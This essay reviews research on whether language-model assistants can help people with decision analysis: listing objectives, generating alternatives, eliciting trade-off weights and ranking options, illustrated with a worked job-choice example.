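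Category headings seemed a promising way to help people think of objectives they had missed. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for a dissertation topic. They then got a second page with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and added an average of 4.5 more. But a second chance to think might have helped even without the headings.

In the next experiment, 158 new MBA students had only one attempt to list objectives. Some wrote on blank lines, some wrote under headings, and some started from four examples. Students with headings wrote longer lists than those with blank lines (12.7 objectives against 9.2), but both groups overlooked an average of 7.9 items on the master list. Those who saw examples did worse, overlooking 10.8. Psychologists have found a similar effect in memory tests, where seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall.

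In the last experiment, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests to extend the list. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the ones they miss are just as important.

| Request | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
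| Warning, then add any | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add any, with four categories | 3.56 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |

Only a fifth of the students who were simply asked to check their lists added any objectives, while most of those who read the warning did. The students rated the additions about as important as their original objectives (7.23 against 7.28 on the nine-point scale). Showing them the categories as well as the warning helped only a little more, and that difference could be due to chance.

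Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own list, try to double it, and only then look at anyone else's. An assistant could easily ask the user to do this, since it takes no knowledge of jobs or startups. But if the assistant opens with its own list, she is in much the same position as the students who started from four examples, and she may find it harder to think of what is missing.

### How a model's lists compare with experts'

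Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested whether a model could produce a list of objectives that an analyst would use. Their benchmarks were six sets of objectives that experienced decision analysts had published, each with a thorough argument that it suited its purpose. The decisions concerned evacuating large buildings, assessing junior soldiers, energy use in the US Department of Defense, cybersecurity, automated driving and early-stage drug development.

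The researchers gave the model two prompts for each decision. The simple prompt was a one-sentence request for objectives, such as a layperson might type, plus an instruction to begin each objective with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed prompt added nine properties, taken from Keeney's work, that a good set of objectives should have, and told the model to give fundamental objectives and leave out means objectives. Both prompts described the setting in general terms to make the model less likely to copy its answer from the published paper.

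Both researchers rated all twelve sets on each property, from 1 (strongly disagree that the set has it) to 7 (strongly agree). Their separate ratings were very close, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They settled the differences and then had at least one author of each original paper check the results, which led to a few changes. These are the medians across the twelve sets:

| Property | What it requires | Median |
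|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can tell what each objective means | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice can affect performance on each objective | 5 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | People can get the information needed to apply the measure | 5 |
| Essential | Every objective is needed to find the best alternative | 3 |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
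| Complete | Nothing that could affect the choice is missing | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | People can judge each objective separately from the others | 2.75 |
| Concise | Similar objectives are grouped together | 2 |

Simon and Siebert found that most of the individual objectives were good, in that they were clear, measurable and could be affected by a decision. The lists as a whole had more problems. Eleven of the twelve had exactly 20 items, with no grouping, yet important objectives were missing. The lists for evacuating a building omitted the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives, and those for automated driving omitted speed and comfort.

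The defence energy lists came closest to complete, scoring 6 and 5.5, and both drug development lists scored 5. The analysts had taken the defence benchmark from public documents, which the model may well have seen in training, so the defence scores could be partly due to memory.

The detailed prompt barely helped. It raised 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six. The model largely failed to follow the instruction to leave out means objectives. Simon and Siebert suggest that the distinction between means and fundamental objectives is familiar to decision analysts but may be too rare in ordinary text for a model to have learned it well.

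### Why a means objective can change the winner

One of the items for automated driving was "Minimize Response Time". A fast response matters because it prevents crashes, so it is a means to safety. Suppose a buyer is comparing System A, which reacts faster and therefore crashes less, with System B, which gives a more comfortable ride. Each scores 100 where it is better and 0 where it is worse. If safety has 45% of the weight and comfort 55%, B wins 55 to 45.

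Adding a row for response time, with as many swing points as safety, changes the weights to about 31% for safety, 31% for response time and 38% for comfort, and A wins by 62 to 38. Nothing about the systems or the buyer has changed, but the table now counts A's quick reactions twice, once for their own sake and again for the crashes they prevent. The buyer could divide safety's original weight between the two rows, but people tend to give an objective more total weight after someone has split it, as happened with job security in the experiment that Smith and von Winterfeldt describe.

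The buyer also can't sensibly weigh response time on its own, because how much a quicker reaction is worth depends on how safe the system already is. With response time on the list, the additive formula no longer fits.

A long list of reasonable objectives can distort a decision more in a consequence table than in conversation. If an assistant tells the user to think about her commute, she can decide that it matters only because it affects her evenings. But if the commute and her evenings each have a row and a weight in the table, the total counts that effect twice, whether or not she notices the overlap.

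Keeney told Simon and Siebert that both lists for evacuating buildings were "better than most individuals could create", but that neither was fit for a proper analysis, which should compare alternatives on fundamental objectives only. His first remark matters despite the scores of 2 and 3, because Simon and Siebert compared the model with specialists who had worked on each problem at length. Someone at home would compare it with her own unaided list, and people's unaided lists are poor too.

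### Better prompts, with an expert's help

Simon and Siebert then tried two ways of improving the lists for cybersecurity and drug development. The first was a version of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. They gave the model nine techniques that analysts use to help people articulate objectives, such as writing a wish list for an ideal alternative. The second was critique, in which they told the model what was wrong with its first list (for example, that two objectives overlapped) and asked for a revision without saying how to fix it.

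Each technique helped a little on its own, but combining them helped much more and cut both lists to six objectives. On cybersecurity, the score for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 to 5 and decomposability from 1.5 to 4.5. The drug development list improved by similar amounts on redundancy and concision. Completeness rose only from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and fell from 5 to 4.5 for drug development, so the techniques were better at removing objectives that didn't belong than at finding missing ones.

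The test covered only two decisions, and the researchers both supplied the expert criticism and judged the outcome. It still shows that the model could produce a more orderly list when somebody pointed out the faults. But an ordinary user would need some training in decision analysis to see those faults.

The researchers recommend a procedure that divides the work between people and the model:

1. People write a list first, so that the model's ideas don't anchor them. The model then writes its own, from a prompt that explains what makes a good set.
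2. People merge the two lists. If an objective appears on only one of them, they keep it only if it is essential and not redundant.
3. The model rewords the merged list to make each objective clearer and easier to measure. People then group similar objectives, remove means objectives and combine any that they can't judge separately.
4. People check the whole set against the real decision, and return to an earlier step if something is wrong.

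To illustrate the process, the researchers returned to defence energy, with an invented human list of nine objectives and a model's list of twelve. The merged list kept the six objectives the two had in common and three others. The model then reworded all nine. In the human half of the third step, the researchers combined two objectives about disruption and attack, and removed operational readiness because it matters only as a means to mission capability. They also dropped the complexity of energy logistics because other objectives already covered its effects, which left six objectives. They noted that, for the most senior decision makers, reducing the vulnerability of supplies might itself be only a means to mission capability and safety.

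Simon and Siebert expect the procedure to help with smaller personal decisions even without an analyst. That seems plausible for the first two steps, since a second list will often remind people of things they forgot. The third step is more doubtful, because a layperson has to spot the overlaps and means objectives that the model missed. An assistant could make this easier by asking the user why she cares about each item, as an analyst would, and using her answers to identify the means objectives.

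### What newer models change

All the sets that Simon and Siebert scored came from GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024. They also ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and found broadly the same strengths and weaknesses, except that Gemini gave shorter lists. The press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), reads as though they had scored all four models, and quotes them as writing that AI "cannot yet distinguish what truly matters". That claim is a conjecture when applied to the models of late 2026, because the scores behind it come from a much weaker model.

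A more recent test, using GPT-5.2, instead measured how much of the content of customer reviews the model's criteria covered. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model proposes criteria for a purchase and the user checks them against the reviews. A procurement executive at a technology company asked for criteria for choosing printers for remote workers, and the model proposed 15, under five headings. The system split the reviews into short passages, and the criteria covered 59.1% of the passages.

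The densest cluster of review text not yet covered by the criteria was about clogged printheads. The executive added a criterion for printhead reliability, and the second-place printer overtook the leader. After 13 rounds of additions and other changes, coverage had reached 68.3% and the top three rankings had stopped changing. Coverage could not have reached 100%, because reviews also contain anecdotes and complaints about delivery.

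The opposite problem appeared when a professor of management used the system to pick a Paris hotel for a business trip. Four of the model's criteria, including distance to meetings and a workspace in the room, matched no reviews, and the professor deleted them. Wu and colleagues call such criteria hallucinated, but that seems too harsh. Executives on a business trip probably care how far away their meetings are, even if no reviewer mentions it. An analyst would have kept distance as an objective and measured it on a map.

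Coverage of reviews is therefore a rough guide to completeness. Reviews show which topics other customers raise, but a person still has to decide which ones matter and whether each is an end or a means. Printhead reliability, for example, looks like a means to good prints and low repair bills. The printer case suggests that a newer model can miss a detail that changes the ranking. The study did not score the lists for redundancy or decomposability, so it does not show whether GPT-5.2 would follow an instruction to leave out means objectives.

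Other researchers have had encouraging results using models to organise decision problems. Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found chatbots useful for collecting and structuring criteria. *LAMDA*, a paper in the journal Decision Analysis, describes a workflow in which a model turns a written account of a problem into an influence diagram, a chart of the decisions, values and uncertainties and how they affect one another. The workflow checks the diagram for faults and has the model regenerate the parts that fail. On a new set of typical decisions under risk, it led to better choices than models made alone or with chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers also applied it to disease control experts' discussions of a hypothetical pandemic. They still expect people to review and refine the diagrams.

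Identifying objectives in what a user has written suits a model better than inventing them for a stranger, because the material is already in the text. If a user has written three long messages about her job, a model could probably sort them into objectives, risks and options, but it could only guess at what she left out.

### Whose list is the right one?

Simon and Siebert chose organisational decisions because people's preferences differ too much for anyone to write a credible reference set for a personal decision. Some organisational objectives, such as being able to evacuate everyone safely from a building, apply whoever is in charge. Bond and colleagues likewise say that a master list is unlikely to exist for most individual decisions. Their lists worked because business students choosing internships want broadly similar things, and because each student decided which items applied.

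The low scores therefore measure how well a model assembles a coherent set of objectives when experts largely agree on what belongs in it, but not how well it would find one particular person's objectives. That could be harder, since the relevant facts are in her head. It could also be easier in one respect, because she can answer questions, whereas GPT-4o Mini had nobody to ask.

Researchers could test this with a version of the 2008 method. The user would write her own list, the assistant would suggest additions, and she would mark the ones that matter to her. A week later she would rate all of them, along with a decoy, without being reminded which were hers. If the assistant's suggestions scored close to her own and well above the decoy, the assistant would have found objectives she holds but had not thought of. People may tick a suggestion simply because it sounds sensible, so the test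 would need both the delay and the decoy.

A fair test should also judge people and models by the same standard. Abbas, Hupman and Monger (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs*, propose a framework for rating what each contributes to a decision and present two benchmark case studies. A user needs this comparison because she is choosing between her own list, the assistant's and a mixture of the two.

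The conversation itself may change what she wants, at least for a while. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) looked at a decision that set personal advancement against commitments to someone close. Some participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to act as a thinking partner. Others read a fixed set of considerations that the researchers compiled from the same three models, and could not reply. Talking to a model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal focus.

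An assistant could have this effect without recommending anything. Suppose a user's partner relies on her being home in the evenings. If she lists her objectives at the end of a long chat about her career, she may give her partner less weight than she would have before the chat or would a week later. She could guard against this by writing a list before the chat and looking at it again a few days later. Bond and colleagues already recommend, for a different reason, that people write their first list alone, so this precaution adds no extra work.

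### From objectives to alternatives

The user asked about two jobs, and the assistant may discuss only those two. This is narrow framing, in which people treat a decision as a choice between the options in front of them when others are available. Her leaning toward the startup makes it worse, because once she is set on it, the only question left seems to be whether to join. Experiments on mirroring don't usually reveal this problem. Pradhan and colleagues, for example, scored each reply on a scale between two opposing answers, so a reply that proposed a good third option would have earned no credit for it.

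People are about as bad at listing alternatives as they are at listing objectives. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015), Siebert and Keeney report five studies of important personal decisions. In the first study, where some good options were not obvious, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives. The ones they overlooked were, on average, as good as the ones they found.

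The omissions matter because of that second finding. If people reliably thought of their best options first, missing the rest would hardly matter. But suppose the user has ten possible moves, thinks of four, and is no more likely to think of a good one than a bad one. There is then a 60% chance that she missed the best one. Equal averages don't prove that the best option is as easy to miss as any other, but they give her little reason to trust that she has already found it.

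The other four studies tested a remedy, which was to use objectives as prompts for new alternatives. Siebert and Keeney found that this increased the number and quality of the alternatives. The method works because each objective directs attention to a different part of the problem. In the user's case, it led to the larger firm, which would not have come up while she was only asking herself whether to join the startup.

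The listed objectives limit how varied the alternatives can be. If she never mentions that she wants to build something from nothing, no one will suggest asking her employer to let her start a new product line, which might give her most of what attracts her to the startup with much less risk. An incomplete list of objectives therefore narrows the search for options and also leaves a row out of the table.

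### How varied are a model's suggestions?

Models quickly produce ideas that are often good. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared new product ideas from GPT-4 with ideas from people by asking consumers how likely they were to buy each product. GPT-4's ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to be in the top tenth. But they resembled each other more, which may leave whole kinds of ideas unexplored.

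For someone choosing a job, the second result may matter more than the first, because a list of ten alternatives is not much use if eight are versions of asking for a raise. Purchase intent is also a poor guide to what suits an individual, because ideas score well on it by appealing to many people. An alternative has to be available to the user too, and a four-day week isn't if her employer won't offer one.

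The researchers suggest pooling ideas from different companies' models as an easy way to get more variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this achieves much. It tested prompts meant to stop models from getting stuck on familiar ideas, and some made individual ideas more novel. But models from different providers converged on similar solutions, with a heavy bias towards digital technology. If that carries over to personal advice, a user who consults three assistants may get three similar lists and take their agreement as a sign that she has covered everything.

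Asking a model to play many different people hasn't solved the lack of variety either. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that every human group produced more varied metaphors than the groups of simulated personas did. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, increased the variety, but the writing became less fluent before the variety came near the human level.

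Better prompts may do more to make a model's ideas varied. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found, like the other studies, that ideas from separate sessions with a model varied less than ideas from separate people. It attributes part of the problem to fixation, in which the first few ideas constrain later ones, as also happens in humans. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced fixation, and combining it with a second prompting strategy produced more varied ideas than people did.

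That result seems to conflict with the study of metaphors, but the two studies used different tasks, and a method that helps a model think of fitness products may not help it write metaphors. Suggesting options to someone deciding about her job is probably closer to product design, since both involve meeting a set of needs. However, the favourable result came from prompts that researchers had designed to increase variety, and few people asking about a job offer will write such prompts.

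Lack of variety hurts the user when the assistant fixates on one kind of option within her own conversation. An assistant that has spent several messages on the startup's salary and equity may well go on to suggest other startups. Much of the concern in this research is instead about markets and societies, where everyone may end up with the same ideas. The user loses nothing if thousands of other people are also told to ask for a raise, provided it is a good idea for her.

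Siebert and Keeney's method could help here because it gives the search several starting points. The user could ask for ways to improve her pay, then ask only about her evenings in a new conversation, and then about job security in another, before comparing any of the results. Each request would leave out the startup and how she feels about it, so the assistant would have no leaning to mirror. It might suggest a transfer to another department or a job with a former client, and she would then have to find out whether either was open to her.

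## Can a model find out what trade-offs a person would accept?

After listing objectives and alternatives, an assistant needs to know how much of one objective the user would give up for another. In the job example, the user's weights implied that a free evening each week was worth about 6,560 a year to her, and the ranking of the three jobs depended on figures like that. Only she can supply these figures, and she may never have thought about them until someone asks.

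### People partly work out their preferences as they answer

Much research on values has assumed that people have fairly well-defined opinions about what they want, which careful questions can bring out. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls this "an article of faith". Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, borrows a joke about three baseball umpires: one calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says "They ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the last umpire's view, which implies that people form preferences when they are asked for them.

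Some of that evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered players two bets with chips worth 25 cents. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the one with the bigger prize higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the other one higher.

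The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result with experiments designed around 13 possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them, though only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Reversals probably happen because naming a price draws attention to amounts of money. People seem to start from the prize and adjust downwards too little. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. In another experiment, 74% of participants preferred 1,600 dollars in a year and a half to 2,500 dollars in five years, yet participants put a higher cash value on the later payment 75% of the time.

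An assistant faces the same problem when it tries to find out how much a user values her evenings. If it asks what raise would make up for losing one, she has to answer in money, and she may give pay more weight than she would if she were choosing between two complete jobs. Neither the raise she names nor the job she chooses obviously shows her true trade-off between pay and evenings.

Her leaning can affect the weights too. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate the importance of salary, holidays, commute and office space before they had seen any job offers. The students then chose between two jobs, each better on two of the four, and rated everything again. The importance they gave to the features on which their chosen job was worse had fallen from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8. A week later it was still only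 4.75, although their ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to their starting point. The group's earlier experiments suggest that such shifts mostly happen before people decide, so they aren't just excuses made afterwards.

The study was small, but it matters here because the user has already drafted her resignation. If the points she gives to evenings and security fell by a similar amount, about a fifth, her totals for staying, the startup and the larger firm would go from 60, 40 and 65 to about 55, 45 and 64. The larger firm would still lead, but the startup would have gained five points without anyone arguing for it. Her leaning can therefore affect the totals through the weights, even though the additive formula has no term for it.

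Analysts deal with unstable answers by asking about the same trade-off in several ways and having the client resolve the conflicts. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* reports two forums that used this approach with members of the West German public on energy policy. Participants' answers to formal questions conflicted substantially with the values they expressed informally, but they were eager to resolve the inconsistencies and were able to do so.

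### Importance means little without a range

When an assistant asks the most natural question, how important each objective is, people tend to think about the objective in general, and their answers change too little when the gap between the alternatives widens or narrows. Swing weighting avoids this by stating the gap in the question.

Suppose the startup had offered 83,000 instead of 110,000, and the larger firm 81,500. The user gave 100 points to a gain of 30,000. If each extra thousand is worth the same to her, a gain of 3,000 should get only 10 points. The weight on pay then falls from 40% to about 6%, while evenings get 55% and security 39%. But if the assistant had only asked how important pay is to her, she might well have given the same answer as before, leaving the weights at 40%, 35% and 25%.

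| Offers and weights | Stay | Startup | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original offers, swing weights | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Smaller pay gap, unchanged weights | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Smaller pay gap, new swing weights | 94 | 6 | 73 |

With unchanged weights, the totals stay the same because the pay scores still run from 0 to 100. The larger firm still ranks first in the table, and the weights imply that she would give up a free evening every week for about 656 a year. With the right weights, she should stay where she is.

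Professionals can run into this problem too. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) quotes an official description of an exercise used to set priorities for organ transplants in the United States. Participants see pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which is more important if all else is equal. The description doesn't mention ranges. Without them, a participant can't tell whether "distance" means an organ travels another 50 miles or another 1,000.

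### Asking, inferring and guessing

A model can ask the user about her trade-offs directly, for example with swing questions. It can also show her pairs of jobs and infer her weights from her choices. Or it can read what she has written about herself and guess how she would answer.

Some systems combine interviews with comparisons. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) describes one for rental listings, in which a model interviews the person to get a first estimate of the weights, then updates it as the person compares listings. Another system, LISTEN, can turn a written description of what someone wants directly into scores for the options.

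Guessing a user's trade-offs from a description takes almost none of their time, but descriptions rarely include the numbers. In one description that Ford and colleagues wrote for their tests, a traveller would pay "somewhat more" for a meaningfully shorter trip. That could mean 20 dollars or 200, and neither a friend nor a model could tell which from reading it.

### Do a model's guesses agree with one another?

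Ford and colleagues tested whether six models' guesses are at least consistent. They wrote nine short descriptions of what a person wants, three each for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and asked the models two kinds of question about each. An item question asks for the most this person would pay for one item. A pair question gives two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. A positive answer means the second price would have to rise.

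Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to 2,400 a month for an apartment that costs 2,000, and up to 2,900 for one that costs 2,300. The first apartment is worth 400 more than its rent and the second is worth 600 more, so the second is the better deal by 200. When the model gets the pair question, it should therefore answer +200. In general, for item x at price p and item y at price q,

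pair answer = [V(y) − q] − [V(x) − p]

where V is the most the person would pay. If a model's answers break this rule, no single set of values can account for all of them. The casino players failed much the same kind of test.

The researchers asked each question 15 times, each time in a new conversation, and compared the averages. None of the models passed. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B were inconsistent on all nine descriptions, and their answers to the item and pair questions disagreed by more than chance would explain in 65% to 88% of comparisons. Qwen 3.6 27B was detectably inconsistent on only four descriptions, with disagreement in 42% of comparisons. Its lower figures probably reflect answers that varied more between runs, which makes inconsistency harder to prove, rather than greater consistency, since its errors on hotels were the largest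 of any model.

Ford and colleagues measured the size of the problem by finding the set of values that best fit each model's answers. For flights and apartments, the typical remaining error was about 2% to 6% of the price. For hotels it was 19% to 45%, perhaps partly because the rooms varied so much, from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night.

These errors usually changed how much better one offer appeared, but not which offer came out ahead. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in only one to six of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. The errors therefore matter less if the user is only choosing between two flights. But weights depend on how much better one option is than another, so a model that misjudges this can go wrong once a table has several rows.

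Breaking a comparison into small steps made the models' answers less consistent. In a side test, the researchers divided a change in flight time or floor area into smaller changes, asked the models about each and added up the answers. GPT-OSS's sum differed from its answer for the whole change by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with 16. The test covered only four changes, but the gap was larger with 16 steps than with two for every model.

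A model could have passed the test without understanding anyone's preferences. If it assumed that every user would trade a free evening for exactly $1,000 a year, its answers could be consistent but wrong about nearly everyone. Failing is more informative because, if a person's preferences do follow the rule, at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong about her. The test can't show which one, because no real people took part. The rule also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her, which may not hold if she is close to the limit of her budget.

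People are inconsistent too, and Ford and colleagues suggest asking them the same questions to see whether models do any worse. Even if models do no worse, a person can resolve her conflicting answers by thinking again, which gives the analyst new information about what she wants. Making a model's conflicting guesses about her agree adds no such information.

### Learning weights from choices

Zilberstein and colleagues asked people recruited through academic communities to choose between pairs of possible results for the American heart transplant system, then fitted weights to their choices. Each result included six measures, among them the years of life gained per donor, the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list, and the average distance a heart travels. The screen showed the actual levels for both options, so participants didn't have to guess at the ranges. The researchers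 asked about the results of the whole system rather than which patient should come first because they think questions about individual patients confuse means with ends.

Each choice rules out some sets of weights. Suppose a user is choosing between two equally secure jobs. If she prefers 110,000 with no free evenings to 80,000 with four, the extra 30,000 is worth more to her than the four evenings. If she then prefers 80,000 with four evenings to 95,000 with none, the evenings are worth more to her than half of that extra pay. Together, the two answers place the value of the evenings between half the value of the extra 30,000 and its full value. The program picks later pairs to narrow this range.

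The 26 people who finished made about 40 comparisons on average. Another 22 gave up after about eight. The method takes so much effort that many people would probably give up if an assistant tried it in an ordinary chat.

Those who finished then answered ten more randomly chosen comparisons. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding comparisons that people said were too close to call. Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave language models these participants' earlier choices and explanations, and asked the models to predict the new answers. The researchers also tried giving the models the fitted weights' predictions.

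| Predictor | Choices and explanations | Also told the weights' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 73.1% | 79.2% |

The fitted weights alone predicted 82.3% of this group's answers. No language model did better, even when given the weights' prediction. The models could override that prediction, and on balance doing so made them less accurate.

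The narrowest gap, between 82.3% and 79.2%, is four answers out of 130, too few to show that the weights beat a model with access to them. The weights beat the best unaided model by 12 answers, which is more convincing. But two of the three models were small, and a stronger one might do better.

The task also suited a simple formula, because the options differed only in the six numbers on the screen. The explanations could add almost nothing to what the choices already reflected. Someone deciding about a job, however, might say that she could never work for her old boss again. A language model would account for how much that matters, but a program that fits weights to pay, evenings and security would not.

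The weights differed a lot from person to person. On average, people gave 37% of the weight to years of life gained (standard deviation 17 percentage points) and 28% to survival on the waiting list (standard deviation 20 percentage points). An assistant that guessed the average weights for everyone would be far off for many of these people, even though most of them were well-educated Americans.

### Asking can make people check less

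An assistant that asks questions should know more about the user, but the questions can also change how they treat its answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, buying a car or getting a smart lock installed. Each decision had three parts, and each part came with a firm requirement and a preference that the instructions left open. The assistant asked half the participants about two of the open preferences before replying, and replied to the rest straight away. Its replies used text the researchers had prepared, and two of the three replies each person saw broke one requirement.

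The assistant never went against what people had told it. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it personally. In a faulty reply, the assistant would arrange for the participant to install it, as requested, but choose a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a reply, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They also accepted more replies unchanged (60% compared with 46%). Some of this difference is a benefit of asking, because they had less reason to request changes to suit their tastes. But they also accepted more of the faulty replies (52% compared with 39%). They felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check its plans, although they did not report trusting it significantly more.

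People were more likely to miss a fault in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of replies with a fault there, compared with 43% of replies with a fault in a part it hadn't asked about. They were also less likely to point out the fault (23% compared with 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions about part of a decision makes that part feel settled. People may also have liked those paragraphs more because they matched the preferences people had just stated. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

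The researchers did not test replies that contradicted a participant's answer. People might notice a contradiction more easily because they have just given the answer, or they might miss it because they assume the assistant listened. A few good questions about her evenings could make someone choosing a job less likely to check how the assistant uses her answers. An analyst guards against this by telling the client what exchange rates her answers imply and inviting her to disagree.

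### Weights taken during a chat

The temporary shift towards personal focus in *Deflecting the Value Compass* suggests that an assistant can affect the priorities it is trying to measure even when it recommends nothing. Rahman, Sadek and Desai told the assistants not to recommend anything or argue for any values, and the instructions didn't name any values. Their 200 American participants first wrote advice for a person in a dilemma and filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their own values, without AI. They did the same for a different dilemma after the chat or the reading, and then once more without AI.

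The questionnaire measures how much weight people put on personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. After chats with each of the three assistants, answers had moved towards the personal side by 0.31 to 0.43 points more on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) than in the group that only read. People gave more importance to values such as success and status, but did not report caring much less about others. The difference from the reading group had disappeared by the end of the next task, minutes later.

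The chats also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain some of the shift. Participants were advising strangers and rating general values, not weighing a raise against their own evenings. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far a chat would move the user's swing weights, though it does show that withholding its opinions doesn't guarantee that an assistant is neutral.

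Even if people construct their preferences as they answer, there is a reason to trust the ones from before the chat over the ones from during it. The user will have to live with her choice for a couple of years, and priorities that fade within minutes are a poor basis for it. The researchers suggest measuring values before the conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay. So the precaution of writing a list before the chat and checking it later applies to weights too. But a few days may not be enough to remove the effect of her leaning, since the students' importance ratings in the job experiment had barely recovered after a week.

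The weights often don't need to be exact. In the user's table, the larger firm comes first as long as pay has between a third and 60% of the total weight, however she divides the rest between evenings and security. If a chat about her career raised the weight on pay from 40% to 50%, the recommendation would stay the same. The program in the transplant study needed 40 comparisons because the researchers wanted weights that they could apply to any future policy. Someone choosing among three known jobs can concentrate on the trade-offs that would change the answer. For this user, the closest choice is between staying and joining the larger firm, and it depends on whether she would give up one free evening a week and ten percentage points of job security for an extra 15,000 a year. An assistant could ask her that at the start and again a week or two later.

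## Can a model fill in a consequence table and rank the options?

Once the user knows her objectives and how much each one counts, an assistant that ranks the jobs has to estimate what each job would lead to, score those consequences on each objective, and combine the scores. It can make mistakes at each step. Its estimates can rest on old facts or a poor forecast. Its scores can reflect an overall impression of the job, or even the order of the rows. When it combines the scores, it can add them up wrongly or switch to a different formula.

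Some errors in the estimates don't change which job ranks first. If the startup job had a 75% chance of lasting two years, instead of the 55% in the table, its security score would rise from 0 to 50 on the same scale. Its total would rise from 40 to 52.5, still below the larger firm's 65. Even if it were as safe as her present job, it would only tie with the larger firm. But an error in the last step can put any of the three jobs first, even if the estimates are good.

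### A whole analysis in one chat

Bohanec and colleagues tested ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on every stage of DEX, a decision analysis method they have used and taught for decades. In the June 2025 sessions they describe, they posed as an ordinary buyer with up to 35,000 euros to spend on an electric car in Slovenia.

DEX uses words where the additive formula uses numbers. Each criterion has a short scale, such as "low", "medium" and "high", and the criteria form a tree in which narrow criteria combine into broader ones. For each broader criterion, a table of rules gives its value for every combination of values of the narrower ones. For example, one of ChatGPT's rules was that a low price and a medium registration fee give a medium purchase cost. These rules determine how much each criterion matters, as weights do in the user's table, so they should come from the buyer.

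The researchers thought the chatbots' trees were as good as the best university students' work. The chatbots also found real cars on sale, with prices before and after the state subsidy. Their data were often old even when newer figures were available, though explicitly asking for recent ones helped. The search also worked better once the tree was complete, because the tree specified which facts to look for.

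The chatbots proposed complete and consistent rules, but these reflected preferences generalised from training text rather than the buyer's own. A buyer could ask for changes, but ChatGPT's tree needed 20 separate rule tables, and tables could change unpredictably during a chat.

ChatGPT rated four of five cars "good" and the fifth, a Fiat 500e, "adequate". It mentioned only three rule tables in its explanation. Higher up the tree, it converted the grades to numbers and averaged them with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, which it called equal. It also graded one car's capability "adequate–good", which was not on the scale. In another session, it wrote out a weighted sum and gave the result as 3.15 instead of 3.2.

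Switching from DEX's rules to an average is the more serious fault. If a buyer sets a rule that a car with poor safety is unacceptable, DEX will reject such a car whatever its other merits. In an average, a low price can make up for poor safety, so the buyer's veto is lost. She would have to read the explanation closely to notice, and Bohanec and colleagues complain that this kind of checking distracts people from the decision.

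The researchers did not count how often these errors occurred, and they judged the results themselves, so we can't tell from the study how reliable either chatbot was. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The researchers recommend drafting the tree with a chatbot and then moving it to DEXiWin, their own software, which applies the rules exactly. For an everyday purchase such as a phone, they think a few simple prompts are enough.

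### Getting the sums right
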